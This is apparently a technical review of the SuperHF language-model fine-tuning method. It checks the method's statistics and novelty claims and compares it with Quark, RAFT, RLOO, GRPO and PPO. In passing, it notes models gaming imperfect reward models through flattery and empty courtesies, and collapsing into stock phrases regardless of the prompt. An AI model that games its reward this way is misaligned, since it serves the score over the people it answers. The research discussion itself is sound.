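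Mukobi and colleagues found a cycle in GPT-4's choices, in which FeedME lost to Alpaca, Alpaca lost to SuperHF trained from Instruct, and that model lost to FeedME. They conclude that GPT-4 shares some of the irrational preferences of humans. But coin flips would also produce 14 cycles on average, because eight models form 56 groups of three and each group would have a one-in-four chance of forming a cycle. With about 20 comparisons per pair of models, none of the three results in the reported cycle differs significantly from an even split.

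According to the appendix, however, GPT-4 judged about 9,200 pairs. Spread over 28 match-ups, that would be more than 300 each, which would make the cycle much harder to dismiss. But every percentage in the win-rate table matches a fraction with a small denominator, such as 19/26 or 5/18, which suggests far fewer comparisons per match-up. The 9,200 may include a separate round of comparisons with the Alpaca set, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

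That second round gave SuperHF a rating of 1527, Alpaca 1508 and RLHF 1444. Under the Elo formula, SuperHF would beat RLHF about 62% of the time and Alpaca about 53%. If the larger sample does belong to this round, these ratings are stronger evidence for SuperHF over the team's PPO baseline than the 45.0% is against it. They also suggest that GPT-4 judged SuperHF to be barely better than its starting model.

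Small samples can't explain every discrepancy. In the win-rate table, untuned LLaMA beats Alpaca 73.08% of the time, or in 19 of 26 comparisons. LLaMA's second-round rating of 1221 implies a win rate against Alpaca of only about 16%, which would make 19 wins in 26 extraordinarily unlikely. LLaMA and Alpaca are the same models in both rounds, so the prompts, the processing of answers or the recording of results must have differed. Until someone finds the cause, the win-rate table is weak evidence for or against SuperHF.

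### Training time

Mukobi and colleagues found that training with their first implementation of SuperHF took about six times as long as with PPO, because SuperHF samples more completions at each step. They had not tried to optimize its speed and expected that it would be easy to make faster. The longest SuperHF runs took 20 hours on a single GPU and the longest PPO runs took 10, while most runs took between three and six.

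The team argues that easier tuning makes up for much of this. A SuperHF run takes six times as much computing time as a PPO run, so SuperHF saves computing time overall if PPO needs more than six times as many runs to find good settings. The researchers did hundreds of PPO runs and could easily have exceeded that ratio, in which case SuperHF would also have saved them months of work. A group that can reuse someone else's PPO settings would save much less.

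## RAFT, expert iteration and later comparisons

Mukobi and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, SuperHF was the first method to combine a supervised loss in an iterative procedure, a reward model that gives a single score without expert demonstrations, and a KL penalty for diverging from the prior. The supervised loss and the scoring were already standard in expert iteration methods, and at least one method from 2022 had all three.

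### Expert iteration

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration to train a neural network to play the board game Hex. The network proposes moves immediately. A tree search, which ran 10,000 simulations per move in most of the paper's experiments, is far slower but finds better moves. In each round of training, the search picks moves, the network learns to imitate them, and the improved network guides the next search toward promising moves. A search guided by a trained network won 97% of its games against the same search without one.

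In one version of the imitation step, the loss is −log π(a\*), where a\* is the move the search chose and π(a\*) is the probability the network gave it. The first term of SuperHF's loss has the same form, but a\* is a whole completion chosen by best-of-16 sampling. Anthony and colleagues also tried a softer target, training a network to predict how often the search had explored each move. This network predicted the search's choice about as well as the first, but it was about 50 Elo points stronger because it had learned which alternatives were nearly as good. SuperHF keeps only the top completion, so it loses this information when the runner-up scored almost as high.

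*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) applied expert iteration to a 70-billion-parameter language model at DeepMind. In one variant, the model generated 96 solutions to each problem, a reward model scored them, and the language model was trained on the highest-scoring solution using SuperHF's loss without the KL penalty. The reward model was trained on whether final answers were correct, not on human preferences.

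This training reduced wrong final answers from 14.8% to 12.7%. Both models also used the reward model to choose among 96 solutions at test time, so training on filtered samples reduced errors further than filtering alone. Uesato and colleagues used no KL penalty, but they restarted each round from the same fine-tuned weights, which also limits drift. SuperHF carries its weights forward through 2,048 steps, so drift can accumulate.

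### Quark

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method that undercuts the novelty claim. The method was meant to stop language models from writing toxic or repetitive text. In each round, the current model writes completions, a reward function scores them, and the algorithm sorts them by score into groups of equal size. The model then trains on every group, with a marker in front of each text to show its group, and so learns which kind of text follows which marker. At test time, the marker for the best group prompts the model to write text of that kind.

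For a completion y with marker r, the loss is

−log pθ(y|r) + β Σ KL(p0||pθ),

where the sum runs over the next-token distributions at each position in y. The penalty is in the loss, as in SuperHF, and has the two distributions in the same order. Quark is therefore a repeated supervised procedure with a single score per text, no need for demonstrations, and a KL penalty. Mukobi and colleagues even mention the score and the penalty in their own summary of it. A narrower claim would survive: SuperHF trains only on the winner, needs no markers, and takes its scores from a model of human preferences between an assistant's answers.

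Quark applies its penalty to every text it trains on, including low-scoring ones, and its pool of texts starts with samples from the untuned model. If SuperHF applies its penalty only to winning completions, Quark matches the formula in the SuperHF paper more closely than SuperHF does.

Lu and colleagues compared Quark with PPO using GPT-2. They sampled 25 completions per prompt and averaged the toxicity of the most toxic one across prompts. This average was 0.527 for the original model, 0.218 with PPO and 0.196 with Quark. They write that human raters found Quark's text less toxic than that of every alternative. On prompts like those used in training, however, 12% of raters favored Quark, 12% favored PPO, and the rest saw no difference.

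### RAFT

SuperHF's closest relative is Reward rAnked FineTuning, which Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, proposed some months before SuperHF. In their main experiments with a chat assistant, they ran this loop:

1. Draw 2,048 prompts.
2. Sample K answers to each prompt from the current model, with K between 8 and 32.
3. Score the answers and keep the best one for each prompt.
4. Fine-tune the model on the winners for two passes.
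5. Start again with the updated model.

RAFT can rank answers within each prompt or across a whole batch of prompts. Dong and colleagues ranked them within each prompt because their reward model had been trained on comparisons between answers to the same prompt. The SuperHF class project also ranked answers within each prompt.

Mukobi and colleagues misleadingly describe RAFT as using expert demonstrations. Dong and colleagues first fine-tuned LLaMA on answers that people had preferred, but RAFT itself then trained only on the model's own answers. They skipped the initial fine-tuning in an experiment with GPT-Neo, and mention answers from people or GPT-4 only as a possible extension. SuperHF's best results also came from a model already fine-tuned on demonstrations, so the use of demonstrations does not distinguish the two methods.

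SuperHF and RAFT differ in the pace of updating. A default SuperHF run uses 2,048 prompts in total, as many as a single round of RAFT, and updates the model after each prompt. RAFT makes many updates in a round, using answers that all came from the model at the start of that round.

RAFT samples and trains in separate stages, so it needs only one model in memory at a time and can sample in large batches. It took between 5 and 7 hours to converge, while the fastest PPO setting took 8.7 hours. SuperHF took about six times as long as PPO. Since RAFT also filters samples but was faster than PPO, SuperHF's slowness probably came from its unoptimized code and from updating after every prompt, rather than from filtering.

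Unlike the SuperHF team, Dong and colleagues also had people judge the answers. On 100 prompts, the judges preferred RAFT 66 times and PPO 14 times when PPO's KL coefficient was 0.1. When it was 0.05, they preferred RAFT 44 times and PPO 32 times, a difference that could be due to chance. As in the SuperHF experiments, the size of the lead over PPO depended on how well PPO was set up.

### Penalizing the ranking or the loss

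RAFT has an optional KL penalty, which changes the score used for ranking:

R′(x) = R(x) − β log(pθ(x)/p0(x)).

The subtracted term, averaged over the model's own completions, is β KL(pθ||p0), with the arguments in the same order as in RLHF. Dong and colleagues put the penalty in the score to save memory, since a program can then compute the two log probabilities one after the other without holding both models at once. SuperHF gets a similar saving by switching its adapters off.

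If one answer scores 2.0 but is ten times as likely as under the prior, and another scores 1.9 and is as likely as before, then with β = 0.1 the first answer's score drops by 0.1 × log 10, to 1.77, and RAFT trains on the second. But RAFT can only select from answers the model has written. If they all end in the same farewell, RAFT trains on that farewell whatever the value of β. SuperHF's penalty adds its own gradient, which pulls the model back toward words that are more likely under the prior, even when none of the sixteen completions contains them.

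Dong and colleagues first suggested the penalty as an extension, then tested it in a later version of their paper. Raising β from 0 to 0.1 lowered the reward from 2.14 to 2.03 and barely changed the fluency and variety of the answers. In the SuperHF experiments, however, a model trained from plain LLaMA without a penalty ended up repeating one stock message. The different starting models may explain much of this contrast, since Mukobi and colleagues found that more values of the penalty coefficient worked well when they started from an instruction-tuned model.

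RAFT can still collapse without a penalty. In an experiment that rewarded positive movie reviews, once the model's reward passed a certain level, it began to write phrases such as "The acting is great" whatever the prompt. Dong and colleagues judged models with a much lower reward to be the best, so stopping training early partly served the same purpose as SuperHF's penalty.

### Whether SuperHF is reinforcement learning

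Mukobi and colleagues present their method as an alternative to reinforcement learning. Its update is nevertheless a policy gradient in a simple disguise. For a superbatch of completions x1, …, xN, a basic policy gradient step follows the average of R(xi) ∇log pθ(xi). The first term of SuperHF's loss gives a step along

Σ wi ∇log pθ(xi), with wi = 1 for the winner and 0 for the rest.

The formula is the same up to a constant, with "won the superbatch" in place of the reward.

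Averaging over many superbatches shows what this reward amounts to. Let F(x) be the share of the current model's completions that score lower than x. Ignoring ties, x wins when all N − 1 rivals score lower, which has probability F(x)^(N−1). Any of the N completions can be the winner, so the average step is

E[N F(x)^(N−1) ∇log pθ(x)].

This is exactly the policy gradient for a reward of N F(x)^(N−1). With N = 16, the reward is 0.0005 for a completion of median quality, 3.3 for one better than 90% of the others, and 13.8 for one better than 99%.

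This reward averages 1, and subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the average policy gradient unchanged. A completion's effective weight is therefore N F(x)^(N−1) − 1, which is negative below roughly the 83rd percentile. SuperHF trains only on the highest-scoring completions, but on average this still lowers the probability of most others, because the probabilities must sum to 1.

The derivation assumes that the completions come from the model being updated. SuperHF takes one step per superbatch, so it meets this condition except that it leaves out the least likely tokens when sampling. RAFT meets it only for the first step of each round. The KL penalty is a separate term whose gradient doesn't need a policy-gradient estimate.

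This view also suggests that SuperHF is stable partly because the weights in a superbatch always add up to 1, whatever the size of the scores. By contrast, the team had to rescale the rewards to help PPO.

Researchers disagree about whether to call these methods reinforcement learning. Anthony and colleagues, Uesato and colleagues, and Lu and colleagues all use the term for their own methods. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) puts RAFT among the "RL-free" methods, while *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) calls it arguably the most basic reinforcement learning algorithm for the purpose. Experiments can show whether PPO's extra parts are needed, whatever the methods are called.

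### Tests against simpler policy gradients

The 2024 survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* describes SuperHF in two short paragraphs that closely follow the original paper. Ahmadian and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues tested filtered fine-tuning using RAFT rather than SuperHF. Their results are relevant to training only on the highest-scoring responses, which both methods do, but not to SuperHF's penalty or its update after every prompt. RAFT is also called rejection sampling fine-tuning, for which Xiong and colleagues cite Meta's 2023 report on its Llama 2 models.

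Ahmadian and colleagues, mostly at the company Cohere, suspected that language models don't need PPO's critic and clipping. These protect against destabilizing updates, which are a danger when training starts from random weights, but a pretrained model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens. In their runs, clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time, and removing it did not make the results worse.

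They went back to REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient, and to a variant called REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO). RLOO samples k completions and weights each by its reward minus the average reward of the others. Here are the weights for four completions, before averaging:

| Rewards | RLOO weights | RAFT weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 6 | −2.67, −1.33, 0, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 3.1 | −1.70, −0.37, 0.97, 1.10 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |

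RLOO weights a close second nearly as much as the best answer and directly lowers the probability of the worst answers. RAFT trains only on the best answer, so its update is the same whether the second-best answer was close or far behind.

Ahmadian and colleagues tested the methods on summarizing Reddit posts and on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, with models of about 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared the results with reference answers for 1,000 test prompts. The table gives the percentage of wins:

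| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, k = 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RAFT, k = 4 | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RLOO, k = 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT, k = 2 | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Direct Preference Optimization | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RAFT beat PPO in every column, which supports the SuperHF team's suspicion that PPO was unnecessary. RLOO beat RAFT in every column when both used the same number of samples, which suggests that the samples RAFT discards hold useful information. With four samples, though, the gaps on dialogue are only 1.6 and 0.8 points, and sampling error alone could produce them. In one column, RLOO also did worse with four samples than with two, which suggests that results may vary by a few points from run to run. REINFORCE with a single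 sample did not beat RAFT with four in any column.

The PPO baseline again looks weak. On dialogue with Llama, its answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with about 60 for RLOO and RAFT at k = 4. PPO's answers could well lose to the references just because they are so short.

Mukobi and colleagues left a comparison of SuperHF with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) for future work. DPO trains on fixed preference pairs without a reward model, and they saw its lack of fresh samples as a limitation. The table also provides indirect evidence for this comparison. RAFT with four samples did better than DPO in all three columns, though by only 1.4 points on dialogue with Llama.

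Ahmadian and colleagues also tested RAFT and RLOO under two conditions that make ranking completions harder. When they added heavy random noise to the rewards, RAFT's training reward fell much more than RLOO's. SuperHF would probably share this weakness because it also uses rewards only to pick the top completion. When they increased the KL penalty in the ranking score, RAFT earned less reward than RLOO and drifted further from the initial model. SuperHF avoids this second problem because its KL penalty doesn't affect which completion is picked.

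### Training on winners in mathematics

Xiong and colleagues tested RAFT on mathematics problems, where a program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 or −1. This removes the imperfect reward model and most of the opportunity to earn reward through flattery and empty courtesies. Three of the researchers had also worked on RAFT and so had some stake in the outcome, but the team tuned the batch sizes and learning rate for every algorithm. In each round, each method generated four answers to each of 1,024 problems.

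The table shows average accuracy on three sets of test problems. GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each answer's reward with the average reward for answers to the same problem. RAFT++ is a variant of RAFT that corrects for changes in the model since it wrote the answers, with clipping like PPO's.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
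| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

Plain RAFT came within a point of PPO on both models, and RAFT++, which corrects for training repeatedly on stale answers, came within a point of GRPO. A large part of RAFT's remaining disadvantage therefore came from that repeated training. SuperHF has less need of such a correction because it takes one step on each superbatch and then samples again. Without clipping, the correction did worse than plain RAFT, so clipping mattered here, contrary to what Ahmadian and colleagues had found.

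RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 rounds, then slowed and fell behind. Over the same period, its entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability, dropped much faster than GRPO's. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the model stopped exploring different ways to solve a problem.

Training on winners can reduce variety even when every winner is correct. Suppose a model is equally likely to choose either of two valid solutions. It samples one, trains on it, and now favors it 55 to 45. The next sample is more likely to be the same solution, and training on that strengthens it again. Neither solution has an advantage on average, but each step away from an even split reduces variety. GRPO, by contrast, makes no update when all four answers are correct, because their rewards all equal the average.

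When Xiong and colleagues raised the upper clipping limit, so that unlikely tokens could gain more probability in one update, entropy fell less and RAFT++ improved in the later rounds. This supports their explanation. SuperHF's penalty should counteract the same loss of variety, as it did in that method's experiments.

Xiong and colleagues also found that REINFORCE improved markedly when they dropped every problem on which all the sampled answers were wrong. GRPO does this automatically, which they say explains most of its advantage over REINFORCE. SuperHF has no such rule. A minimum score could serve the same purpose, but it would be hard to set because scores from a reward model trained on comparisons have no natural zero and may not be comparable across prompts.
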